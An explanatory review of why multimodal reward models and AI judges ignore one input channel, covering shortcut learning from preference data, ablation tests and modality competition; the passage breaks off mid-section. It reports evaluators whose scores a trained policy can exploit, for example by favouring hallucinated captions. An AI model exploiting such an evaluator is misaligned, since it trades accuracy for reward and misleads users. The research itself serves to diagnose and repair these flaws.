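# Why multimodal evaluators learn to ignore one input channel

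## Reward models, judges and what it means to ignore an input

An evaluator is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of another AI model. Developers rely on evaluators because people are too slow and too expensive to grade every answer in a training run. The first evaluators for language models took in only text, but newer ones also accept pictures, sound and video. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests evaluators on nine tasks that span text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each kind of input is a channel (research papers say "modality"). A multimodal evaluator has at least two channels, but its verdict may not depend on all of them. When an evaluator compares two answers to a question about a photograph, its verdict often stays the same if the photograph is removed.

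### Two kinds of evaluator

A reward model is an evaluator trained on preference data to output a single number. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". The labels can come from people, automatic correctness checks, or the judgments of other language models (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*).

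To build the model, developers usually take an existing language model, cut off the part that outputs words and attach a small layer that outputs a score. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, did this with InternVL2-8B, an open model that accepts images. They trained it with the standard loss for such data, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry. For one pair of answers to a question about an image, the loss is

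$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(v, q, a_c) - r(v, q, a_r)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the image, $q$ the question, $a_c$ the chosen answer and $a_r$ the rejected one. The function $r$ gives the reward model's score for an answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is better. Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$, the average loss over all pairs. For a pair with equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2.

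The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Both answers come with the same picture, so a bonus for a sharp photograph raises both scores equally and leaves the loss unchanged. The picture can affect the ranking only through how well it fits the words of each answer. The loss also has no term for how the model arrives at the ranking. If chosen answers tend to share some pattern of wording, a model can reduce the loss by scoring the wording. Li and colleagues tested this possibility by training reward models with the images deleted.

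A judge is a general-purpose model prompted to grade answers. The prompt contains instructions, the question and one or more answers, and the model returns its verdict as text. With one widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, the judge impartially compares two answers on criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, then chooses A, B or a tie. With other prompts, it scores a single answer from 1 to 10. A judge therefore gets its standard for a good answer from a few lines of instructions and its general training, whereas a reward model has to infer that standard from thousands of labelled pairs.

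The boundary between reward models and judges is a little blurry. Jin and colleagues trained a scoring model with the Bradley-Terry loss on 317,000 preference pairs, keeping its image and audio encoders fixed. They also trained a model that writes an explanation and then picks the better answer. This second model works like a judge but learned from 10,000 samples of preference data.

The usual measure for both kinds of evaluator is accuracy, the share of pairs on which its choice matches the label. Random guessing would score 50%.

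### From scores to training

The simplest use of an evaluator is to pick answers. The policy (the model that developers want to train, select or supervise) writes, say, 16 answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-N sampling, and it doesn't change the policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It runs as a loop:

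1. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The evaluator scores the answer.
3. An optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with better-than-average scores become more probable and the rest less probable.

The loop then repeats, often for thousands of batches or more. Lambert describes a common safeguard, which is to run a frozen copy of the starting model alongside the policy and penalize the policy for drifting too far from it.

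A policy trained on an evaluator's scores picks up the evaluator's blind spots. If a caption's score does not depend on the picture, an inaccurate caption can score as high as an accurate one, and training will favour whichever wording scores best. Benchmark accuracy only partly predicts how well an evaluator will work in training. Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model for reinforcement learning depends on the training set-up, and that the policy can end up much worse when it and the reward model come from different model families.

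### Three situations that look alike

People say that an evaluator "ignores the image" in three quite different situations.

Some items can be judged without the image. Suppose the question asks for the total on a photographed receipt, and one answer reads "the items cost 12 and 9, so the total is 23". Anyone can reject that answer without seeing the receipt, and an evaluator that does so has made no mistake. Existing benchmarks seem to contain many items that a model can get right from text alone. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that frontier models without images keep, on average, 70–80% of the accuracy they have with images, including lucky guesses. Those models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge given the same questions has the same text available.

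In other cases, the evaluator cannot read the image. The print on the receipt may be too small, or the encoder, which turns pixels into the numbers a language model works with, may have lost the digits. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) call this a visual-representation failure.

Other evaluators can read the image but do not use it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. The question asks for the name of the park in a photograph of a bench, but the photograph does not show the name. One answer admits this, and the other invents a name and claims it is inscribed on the bench. Human annotators preferred the honest answer. The judge picked the invented name, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the image did not show the name. Veikherman and colleagues call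 this kind of error a visual-utilization failure.

They stress that the last two situations produce the same final answer but need different repairs. A better encoder helps with the unreadable receipt but not with the park bench. To tell the two apart, researchers can ask the model the question directly, as Zou and colleagues did, or train a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover the fact from the model's internal activations. A probe can succeed on spurious cues or miss a signal that is there. A correct direct answer shows that the model can read the image under one prompt, but the verdict came under another. This is less of a concern for most current designs, because the image comes before the question in the input and each position can draw only on what precedes it. The internal representation of the image is therefore the same whether the prompt asks for an answer or a verdict.

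### Removing the image and swapping it

The removal test blanks or withholds one channel and measures what changes. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) applies it to 26 models acting as judges. Each judge marks an answer from 1 to 10 with the real picture, then marks the same answer with a black image instead. A reliable judge should lower the mark, since it can no longer check the answer against the picture. The paper reports the drop as a share of the largest possible drop, so a fall from 9 to 5 is 4 points out of a possible 8, or 0.5. Other researchers compare accuracy on labelled pairs with and without the images, and the image reliance score of Zou and colleagues measures this kind of difference.

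A large drop in accuracy when the image is removed is good evidence that the image mattered, but the absence of a drop is much harder to interpret, even leaving aside items that never needed the image. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) describes two cases in which accuracy does not change although the model used the image. In the first, the model misreads the image and answers wrongly, then answers wrongly again without it. In the second, the right output is "these do not match", as with a photograph of a dog and a caption about a cat, and the output is still "no match" when the photograph is removed. The second case is a concern for anyone who tests judges, because a large part of a judge's job is to reject answers that contradict the image.

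*MIRAGE* shows models describing images that nobody gave them and reasoning from the description, so the no-image run does not cleanly isolate what the text supports. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison of answers with and without the image as a behavioural proxy, since the same answer could come from the picture in one run and from a guess in the other. *Learning to Look* (2026) adds a control. It uses 10,752 phrases that each describe an object in a photograph, and asks the model the same yes-or-no question with the right image, with no image and with a mismatched one. The correct outputs are yes, no and no. Without the right-image condition, a model that always outputs "no" would score perfectly.

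How insensitive a model appears also depends on how much of the image is degraded. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred images and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. On 200 items with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the whole image left the output nearly unchanged on 6% of items, while blurring only the region the question was about left it nearly unchanged on about 42%. A model can evidently depend on having an image and still respond very little to the part that holds the answer.

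The swap test replaces a channel's content with content from elsewhere. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) shuffled the images among test items, so that each question was paired with another question's image, and measured the fall in accuracy. They chose shuffling because the channels in a trained model are entangled and one can't be cleanly removed. Shuffling also ensures that the model still receives a real image. The score can be negative if the correct images were misleading the model. *SHAPE* (2022) separates swaps within a class from swaps across classes, and argues that their effects can be opposite and cancel in an average.

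What an image-replacement test can show about an evaluator depends on the replacement. Lee and colleagues insert a random, unrelated image and expect the score to fall, which makes sense for a judge that scores one answer at a time. This works less well for a judge that compares two answers, because an unrelated image usually makes both wrong and leaves no correct verdict to check against. A better replacement is an image that makes the rejected answer the right one, such as a second receipt with the total given in that answer. A working evaluator must then reverse its verdict. If it does not, the image did not determine the verdict, though the test does not show whether the evaluator could not read the digits or did not use them. Passing the random-image test is limited evidence that an evaluator uses the image, since a coarse reading is enough to tell a kitchen from a park.

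### One hundred pairs

An invented example shows how far an accuracy gap can mislead. An evaluator compares 100 pairs of answers, first with the images and then without. It is right on 70 pairs with the images and on 68 without them, which looks like an evaluator that hardly uses its eyes. The pair-by-pair record might be this:

| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
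| Right with the image | 59 | 11 | 70 |
| Wrong with the image | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The image changed 20 verdicts, 11 for the better and 9 for the worse, so the number of correct verdicts rose by only 2, from 68 to 70. Those two totals alone are compatible with anything from 2 to 62 changed verdicts, so a small accuracy gap does not by itself prove that the evaluator ignored the image.

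The same cancellation appears in real data. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of meaningless pseudo-words in front of exam questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not change. Its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 4.3 percentage points, up or down, and fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

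The pseudo-words changed answers even though they carried no information. Removing an image also disturbs the input, so 20 changed verdicts do not prove that the evaluator used what the image showed. Some verdicts would change on a plain rerun, because models sample their outputs at random. Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise by resampling the answers from the undisturbed condition, and subtract it. A tester could also make harmless edits to the image, which should not change the verdict. If reruns and harmless edits changed 6 verdicts in the invented example, roughly 14 of the 20 could be attributed to the image's content.

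Even those 14 might be weak evidence. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least as uneven as 11 to 9 about four times in five. This evaluator may well respond to the image but read it badly, which is a different fault from ignoring it.

There are four competing explanations for why evaluators so often give the same verdict when one of their input channels is removed. The preference data may be biased, so that a model can do well in training by using a text-only shortcut (a pattern in the wording that predicts the preferred answer). During joint training, the channel a model learns early, usually text, may stop it from learning the others. The judging criteria may favour detailed text, so that even a judge that can read the picture prefers the more detailed answer. Finally, the evaluator may be right to discount a channel it reads poorly.

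The papers disagree about how common the neglect is once items that never needed the image are excluded. They also disagree about whether the information is missing from the evaluator's internal representations or present but unused, and about which interventions restore its use: different data, a different training procedure, a different prompt or a better encoder.

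## The case that the preference data can be answered from text alone

A reward model learns whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. That may be accuracy about the image, but it may just as easily be who wrote the answer, its length, or a few telltale phrases. On this view, an evaluator that ignores the image has learned its training data well, and the problem lies in the data.

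Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, put the argument in exact form. They assume a scorer flexible enough to represent any function, and a loss that compares each chosen answer in a batch with the rejected answers to other prompts. The loss is then lowest when the score equals, up to a constant and a scale factor,

$$s^*(v,q,a)=\log\frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(a\mid v,q)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(a\mid v,q)}$$

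The numerator is the probability of answer $a$ among chosen answers to question $q$ about image $v$, and the denominator is its probability among rejected ones. A phrase that is ten times as common in rejected answers as in chosen ones, and unrelated to anything else in them, lowers the score by log 10, or about 2.3, whether or not it is true of the image. Once the wording has separated a pair by 5 points, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on that pair is 0.007, so even a perfect reading of the image could reduce the loss by no more than that.

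### Guessing from the question

The worry that a model can answer from text alone is older than reward models. It arose early in visual question answering, in which a model answers a short question about a picture. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) describes a model trained to answer from the question alone. On the full version of DAQUAR, an early benchmark, it scored 17.15%, compared with 19.43% for the best model variant with pictures. On a reduced version of the benchmark, the scores were 32.32% and 34.68%. People who tried the questions without the pictures got only 7.86% right, so common sense can't fully explain the model's score. The model had presumably learned which answers were frequent in that dataset.

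*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) gives an example of this. Models learned that "white" is the usual answer to questions that begin "what color is the", and when asked the color of a plate, they relied on that more than on the image. To test for this, the paper re-split two standard datasets so that the usual answer to each type of question differed between training and test. A model that had memorised the usual answer from training would get the test question wrong. The out-of-distribution tests of reward models described below use much the same logic.

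Current models can still guess answers without the image, though raw scores exaggerate how well they do it. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49–60% on 960 multiple-choice items without the image and 57–94% with it. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the score expected from random guessing. Before this correction, a small model appeared to keep 83% and 85% of its accuracy on two benchmarks without images. After the correction, it kept 27% and 66%.

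A preference pair gives a model far more text than a question does, since it contains two complete answers. To test how this affects training, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 pairs, once with the images and once with every image removed. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better, on a benchmark for hallucination (describing things that aren't in the picture).

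### Familiar and unfamiliar data

*The Devil Is in the Details* examines the same question for reward models. Li and colleagues chose three preference datasets that cover similar tasks but differ in how the pairs were made. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V annotated four model answers to each of about 79,000 instructions. POVID has about 16,000 instructions, each with a standard answer as the chosen response and a copy with invented details as the rejected one. For RLHF-V, the smallest at about 5,000, people corrected errors in models' answers. Li and colleagues trained one InternVL2-8B reward model on each dataset and tested each model on held-out pairs from all three, with no image shared between training and test sets.

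| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averages 91.4% on in-distribution data (the diagonal) and 68.1% on out-of-distribution data (the off-diagonal cells). The POVID model is perfectly accurate on POVID but slightly below chance on RLHF-V. The amount of data doesn't explain the gap. A model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, while the POVID model, trained on five times as many, averaged 53.9%.

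Li and colleagues then deleted the images. Models that never saw an image in training or testing scored 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5% on familiar data, an average loss of 1.2 points. So the wording is enough to find the preferred answer in these datasets. That alone doesn't prove that a model with access to the images relies on the wording, but models trained with images and tested without them lost only 2.8 points, which comes close to proving it.

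The text-only models did poorly on the datasets they hadn't trained on. This suggests that they hadn't mainly learned to spot errors in the wording that may be legitimate evidence, as in the answer that added up a receipt wrongly. That skill should have carried over, because all three datasets aim to reward faithful and helpful answers.

To measure how closely the ordinary models follow the text-only ones, Li and colleagues define Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). They train a text-only model on the same dataset and from the same starting weights as the ordinary model, then split an unfamiliar test set into the pairs the text-only model gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. SFD is the ordinary model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. Suppose the text-only model is right on 240 of 400 pairs. If the ordinary model is right on 204 of those 240 (85%) and on 72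 of the other 160 (45%), SFD is 40 points, even though overall accuracy is 69%.

That invented case is typical. Across the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. Neglect of the image explains only part of this. Some pairs are hard for any model and some are mislabeled, and both kinds tend to be among the text-only model's failures. An evaluator that used its images well would therefore still have an SFD above zero, though it isn't clear how far above.

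### How an inserted error gives itself away

POVID is the clearest example of where a text-only shortcut comes from. Its rejected answers are good answers with hallucinations added, usually descriptive details that the question didn't ask for. A model can learn to reject answers with such details without ever checking whether they are true. When Li and colleagues lightly edited the two answers in one example, the ordinary and text-only models both failed to prefer the right one. This is a single hand-made case, but it is consistent with the collapse in the table.

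Length can't account for much of the text-only models' accuracy. The chosen answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would therefore score at most 68.5% on POVID, far below the text-only model's 99.5%, and a preference for short answers learned there would usually be wrong on RLHF-V. Li and colleagues also cut each test set down to balance the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, and the text-only models lost only a little accuracy. The remaining cues are subtler than length, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could find and remove them all by hand.

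The closest thing to a replication is an experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues, who deliberately produced a similar failure. They trained a scorer to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The captions differed in author, length and style as well as in accuracy. The scorer got 36% of pairs right, well below chance, on Multimodal RewardBench, a standard test of evaluators. When it selected among a policy's answers, it consistently picked captions with more hallucinations.

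POVID is still used to train judges. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) lists it as one source of its training data.

### Training against a text-only twin

Since they expect shortcuts to survive any cleaning, Li and colleagues leave the pairs as they are and change how much each one counts. Their method trains two copies of the reward model side by side:

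1. The main model scores both answers with the image, which gives a loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the pair.
2. A twin with the same starting weights scores the same answers without the image, which gives a loss $\mathcal{L}_t$.
3. The two losses give a weight, the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient:

$$\text{SFC} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

4. The main model trains on $\text{SFC} \cdot \mathcal{L}$. The method treats the weight as a fixed number at each step, so neither model can lower its loss by manipulating it.

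After training, the developer discards the twin, and the main model runs at its usual cost.

Suppose the twin does badly on one pair ($\mathcal{L}_t = 1.2$, a 30% probability on the right answer) and the main model does better ($\mathcal{L} = 0.4$, or 67%). The weight is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, so the pair contributes 0.30 to the loss. On another pair, the answer can be guessed from the wording, so $\mathcal{L}_t = 0.1$ and $\mathcal{L} = 0.3$. The weight is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the pair contributes 0.075. The weighting therefore makes the pair that needs the image count four times as much as the easy one, up from 1.3 times.

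The weighted loss equals $\mathcal{L}\mathcal{L}_t/(\mathcal{L}+\mathcal{L}_t)$, which is always smaller than $\mathcal{L}_t$, so a pair that the twin has already solved contributes almost nothing, however badly the main model does on it. Li and colleagues also interpret the weight in terms of information. If the image removes a fraction $\rho$ of the uncertainty that the text leaves, the weight is roughly $1/(2-\rho)$, which runs from 0.5 for a useless image to 1 for a decisive one. This assumes that both models are fully trained. During training, a weight can drop below 0.5, as it does for the easy pair above.

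Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. SFD decreased in all six combinations. Smaller models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data.

Li and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-64 selection among InternVL2-8B's answers, and GPT-4o graded the winners on three benchmarks:

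| Selector | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting helped in all nine comparisons, sometimes only slightly. The results without reweighting are more worrying. Choosing the best of 64 answers with a biased evaluator can be worse than not selecting, as happened with the RLHF-V selector on MM-Vet and the POVID selector on LLaVA-Bench.

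The gains support the data explanation, because the pairs and the architecture stayed the same and only the pairs' weighting changed. But giving less weight to pairs that can be solved from the text alone also changes what the model learns first, so the training process could explain the gains too.

### Text-only preference data can help

A reward model trained only on text can judge answers about images better than one trained on multimodal data, which suggests that text is not simply a contaminant. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images, separately on each of eleven preference datasets and tested each resulting model on three multimodal benchmarks. The model trained on Ultra-Hard, a set of 63,000 text-only pairs, averaged 71.5, while the one trained on MMPR, a set of 2 million multimodal pairs, averaged 64.0. The best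 single dataset was still multimodal, with an average of 74.0.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the text-only results largely to material on safety and mathematics, where much of an answer's quality can be judged from the text. On items that test for hallucination, the four text-only sets they examined in detail reached 57.6–62.6%, while two multimodal sets, MMPR and RLAIF-V, reached 95.5% and 92.4%. Text preferences seem to teach a good deal about good answers in general but very little about checking an answer against a picture.

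The 92.4% is probably inflated. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 items in this benchmark, VL-RewardBench, overlap with RLAIF-V. Their models trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on the overlapping items, compared with 60–64% for models that had never seen the data, but had no lead on the other items. Wording may also raise scores on hallucination items, if the wrong answers in training and test share a style. Only a test without the images would show whether it does.

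The BaseReward model is trained on 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets, some text-only and some multimodal. When it was used to train a 3-billion-parameter policy, the policy's score rose from 45.2 to 46.4 on a test of real-world perception and from 43.1 to 45.4 on a hallucination benchmark. These gains are modest, but they show that a reward model trained on plenty of text can still provide a useful signal for visual tasks. *MSRL* (2026) goes further by training in stages. Its reward model first learns from about a million text-only preferences, with the vision components frozen, then moves on to captions and finally to images.

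Text in the preference data is a problem only when its wording predicts the label in one dataset for reasons that don't hold in others.

### When the answers are pictures

Some of the best evidence for the narrower claim comes from evaluators that neglect the text. Reward models for image generators compare two pictures made from the same written prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these models learn what looks attractive and neglect what the prompt asked for. HPSv3, a reward model trained on more than a million pairs, led one generator to draw a photorealistic portrait on a black background when the prompt specified a flat vector logo on white.

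Before preference training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model HPSv3 was built from, scored 83.4% on a test that requires matching pictures to captions with the same elements in different arrangements. After training, its score fell to 66.9%, while accuracy on human preferences rose from 56.6% to 66.8%.

Both images in each of these pairs share the same prompt, so any cue that works on its own must be in the images, whereas with written answers it must be in the text. Evaluators neglect the input that both sides share, as we would expect if the neglect comes from the data. If it happened because text is always easier to use, HPSv3 would neglect the images instead of the prompt.

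Su and colleagues reversed the pairing with CrossPairs, which show one image with a correct and an incorrect caption. Any bonus for an attractive image cancels, so the model has to learn how well the image fits each caption. CrossPairs made up 24% of the training mixture. The resulting 2-billion-parameter model matched human preferences 66.3% of the time, about as well as the best existing reward models, and did much better at reading images.

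### Pairs that need the image

For written answers, the equivalent is to hold the answer fixed and change the image, so that any score for the wording alone cancels out. Wang and colleagues had already done this in 2024. Besides using ordinary pairs, their method trains the policy to assign an answer a higher probability given the original image than given a crop that has lost much of the content. Bunny's score on the hallucination benchmark rose from 2.28 out of 6 with standard DPO to 2.96, though part of the gain may come from another loss term that keeps the chosen answers probable. *PEA-DPO* (2026) analyses the same weakness in multimodal DPO and calls it across-image insensitivity, meaning that the model cannot effectively distinguish the effects of a better-matching and a worse-matching image on its answers.

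Most dataset builders have instead tried to make the two answers alike in everything except what they claim about the picture. Li, Fan and colleagues changed a single word in a caption, so that a red fence became a blue one, and kept author, length and style fixed. With the base model frozen and 15,000 pairs of each kind, a small scoring layer trained on the edited captions scored 3 to 4 points higher on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench than one trained on RLAIF-V. When the whole language model could adapt, training on RLAIF-V gave better results on those categories. They also tried using captions of entirely different images as the rejected answers. Training accuracy reached 99%, but the benchmark score fell below that of the untrained model.

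*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to alter a colour, count or position in a correct answer while keeping the reasoning plausible. Untrained judges reliably rejected answers that had both a visual error and faulty reasoning, but their accuracy fell by more than 10 points when the visual error was the only fault. Training on such data raised one judge's accuracy on the purely visual errors from 76.6% to 85.7%.

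POVID also consists of correct answers with errors inserted, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *DT2IT-MRM* that reward models learn the patterns that distinguish an edited answer from an original. They have a single model write all the candidate answers to a prompt, so that chosen and rejected answers share a style. If every candidate is good, they add noise to the image and have the same model answer again, so that the errors come from the degraded image rather than from editing. Together with cleaned-up older datasets, this produced 929,000 pairs and an average score of 80.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 75.2% for BaseReward, which used nearly three times as much data. The default model also has a newer base, so the debiased pairs can't explain all of the improvement.

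*A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (2026) varies how much its items depend on the image. Each item has a stated preference and four possible actions, in versions where the image matters a lot or only a little. In the strictest version, the answers refer to objects by the letters on boxes drawn in the picture, so a reader without the picture can't tell which objects are meant.

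### Two cues, one learned

The existence of a text shortcut in the data doesn't explain why a model takes it, and better datasets don't fill this gap in the explanation. VLFeedback and RLHF-V contain a text cue, but their images also carry information about which answer is right. A model could reach a low loss by learning either cue or both.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that models learn easy features first, and that a useful visual detail is hard to pick out from everything else in an image. To test this, they varied how many tiles the model could cut an image into, since more tiles preserve finer detail. Accuracy didn't change on familiar data but generally improved on unfamiliar data for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, so how easily a model can pick out visual detail does matter. However, going from 6 tiles to 12 barely reduced SFD. The other obvious possible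 explanation is competition between channels during joint training.

Even with identical data, the amount of neglect evidently also depends on how the model produces its score. When Su and colleagues trained on the same preference pairs but used the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score, instead of a new scoring layer, the model kept most of its visual ability but matched human preferences about 2 points less often.

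A stronger shortcut does not always do more harm. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trains small models to tell whether the sum of a list of numbers is odd or even. The models can take a shortcut by checking whether the largest number is odd or even. Raising the share of examples on which the shortcut works from 50% to 90% made models with enough capacity *more* likely to learn the real rule. The proposed reason is that the model masters the shortcut quickly, its loss on those examples drops to almost nothing, and the exceptions then dominate the updates. That mechanism needs exceptions, which are rarer in POVID. The 90% shortcut fails on one example in ten, while the text-only model gets about one POVID pair in 200 wrong.

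## The case that joint training lets one channel crowd out another

On the optimisation view, a reward model can neglect a useful cue in the picture because it learns about the wording and the picture from the same error. If the model eliminates most of the error early in training by using the wording, it has little error left from which to learn about the picture. Researchers call this modality competition.

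### Learning from a shared error

A model with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Let $x_A$ be a feature of the text and $x_B$ a feature of the image. The model predicts $\hat y = w_A x_A + w_B x_B$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$, where $e = y - \hat y$ is the remaining error. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_A = \eta\, e\, x_A, \qquad \Delta w_B = \eta\, e\, x_B$$

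Both changes contain the same $e$. When the error reaches zero, the image weight stops moving, however useful the image could have been.

Suppose the target is 1, the text feature is 3, the image feature is 1, the learning rate is 0.05 and both weights start at zero:

| Step | Error before the step | Text weight after | Image weight after | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
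| 2 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.088 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

The text ends up supplying 0.9 of the prediction and the image 0.1. A model trained on the image alone would have reached an image weight of 1 and made the same prediction. The text feature is three times as large as the image feature but contributes nine times as much, because a feature's size multiplies both its weight update and its contribution to the prediction.

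*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) gives the same derivation for a prediction layer that adds a text part and a visual part, and points out that the visual gradient can vanish while the visual features are still poor. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a nonlinear network trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When a slight shift of the points made the classes separable by a straight line, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Without the shift, it used both coordinates.

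The Bradley-Terry loss also scales every gradient from a pair by the same factor, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Once the model scores the chosen answer 5 points higher because of its wording, the vision encoder gets a training signal from that pair about 75 times weaker than at the start of training.

The linear example is limited because its two inputs are redundant. If the image also explained cases that the text could not, the remaining error on those cases would eventually lead this model to learn from the image. The derivation therefore predicts that the model will permanently ignore redundant information but only be slow to learn the rest. For a model to permanently ignore useful information, the network would have to be deeper or training would have to stop too early.

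### When an extra channel makes a network worse

The problem became prominent in video classification. A network that receives both frames and sound should never do worse than one that receives only frames, since it could set the weights on the sound to zero. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* that training often fails to reach this solution. On Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 clips of 400 human actions, a network trained on frames alone was right 72.6% of the time. Adding sound lowered accuracy to 71.4%. Adding optical flow, which records how things move between frames, lowered it to 71.3%, and adding both lowered it to 70.0%.

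The joint networks generally did better on the training data, so the problem was overfitting, and the channels overfit at different rates. Wang and colleagues measure this with an overfitting-to-generalisation ratio. Let $O$ be the gap between validation loss and training loss, and let $\Delta G$ be the fall in validation loss between two checkpoints. Then

$$\text{OGR} = \left|\frac{\Delta O}{\Delta G}\right|$$

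If training loss falls by 0.8 and validation loss by 0.4, the gap grows by 0.4 and the ratio is 1. If training loss falls by only 0.5 and validation loss still falls by 0.4, the gap grows by 0.1 and the ratio is 0.25.

Their remedy, gradient blending, gives each channel its own classifier and adds another for the combined features. It trains each one briefly to measure $\Delta O$ and $\Delta G$, then weights that classifier's loss in proportion to $\Delta G/\Delta O^2$. In the example above, the second channel's loss would get 16 times the weight of the first's (40 to 2.5). With blending, the network that used frames and sound reached 74.7%, or 75.8% when the weights were recomputed during training.

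This result is good evidence that joint training can waste a channel, but not that the network ignored one. The sound channel overfit the most, so the network arguably learned too much from it. Wang and colleagues also excluded tasks that need both channels, such as checking whether sound and video are synchronised, where joint training had worked well. Accuracy dropped on tasks that one channel can largely solve alone, as is also the case when preference data contains a text-only shortcut.

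*Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring neglect. Its networks have a branch for each channel, with connections between the branches. A channel's conditional utilisation rate is the fraction of its accuracy that the other branch loses when it stops receiving information from that channel. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the rate is 20/80, or 0.25. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour.

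Wu and colleagues propose that joint training is greedy: the network relies on whichever channel it learns fastest and doesn't go on to learn the others. As a control, they trained networks on two copies of the same input. The imbalance between the copies averaged about zero over many runs, compared with about 0.4 for depth and colour. The preference for depth therefore came from the data and not from an asymmetry in the network.

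They also tried to correct the imbalance with an algorithm that tracks how fast the network is learning from each channel and, when the difference gets too large, takes a few training steps that favour the slower one. The most striking result came from handwritten digits shown as a coloured image and a grey one, where colour predicted the digit in training but hardly at all in testing. A network trained on the grey images alone was right 99% of the time, the joint network 45%, and the rebalanced joint network 91%.

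That case closely resembles a text-only shortcut. On data without a planted shortcut, accuracy rose much less, from 90.1% to 91.4% for 3D objects and from 79.8% to 80.2% for gestures. When the gesture network started from pretrained weights, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 83.8%, less than the variation between runs. Crowding out seems to reduce accuracy most when the fast channel's cue fails on new data.

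### A proof of competition

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that a jointly trained network can fail to learn a channel that would have been enough for nearly every example. In their data model, each example belongs to one of $K$ classes and has two channels:

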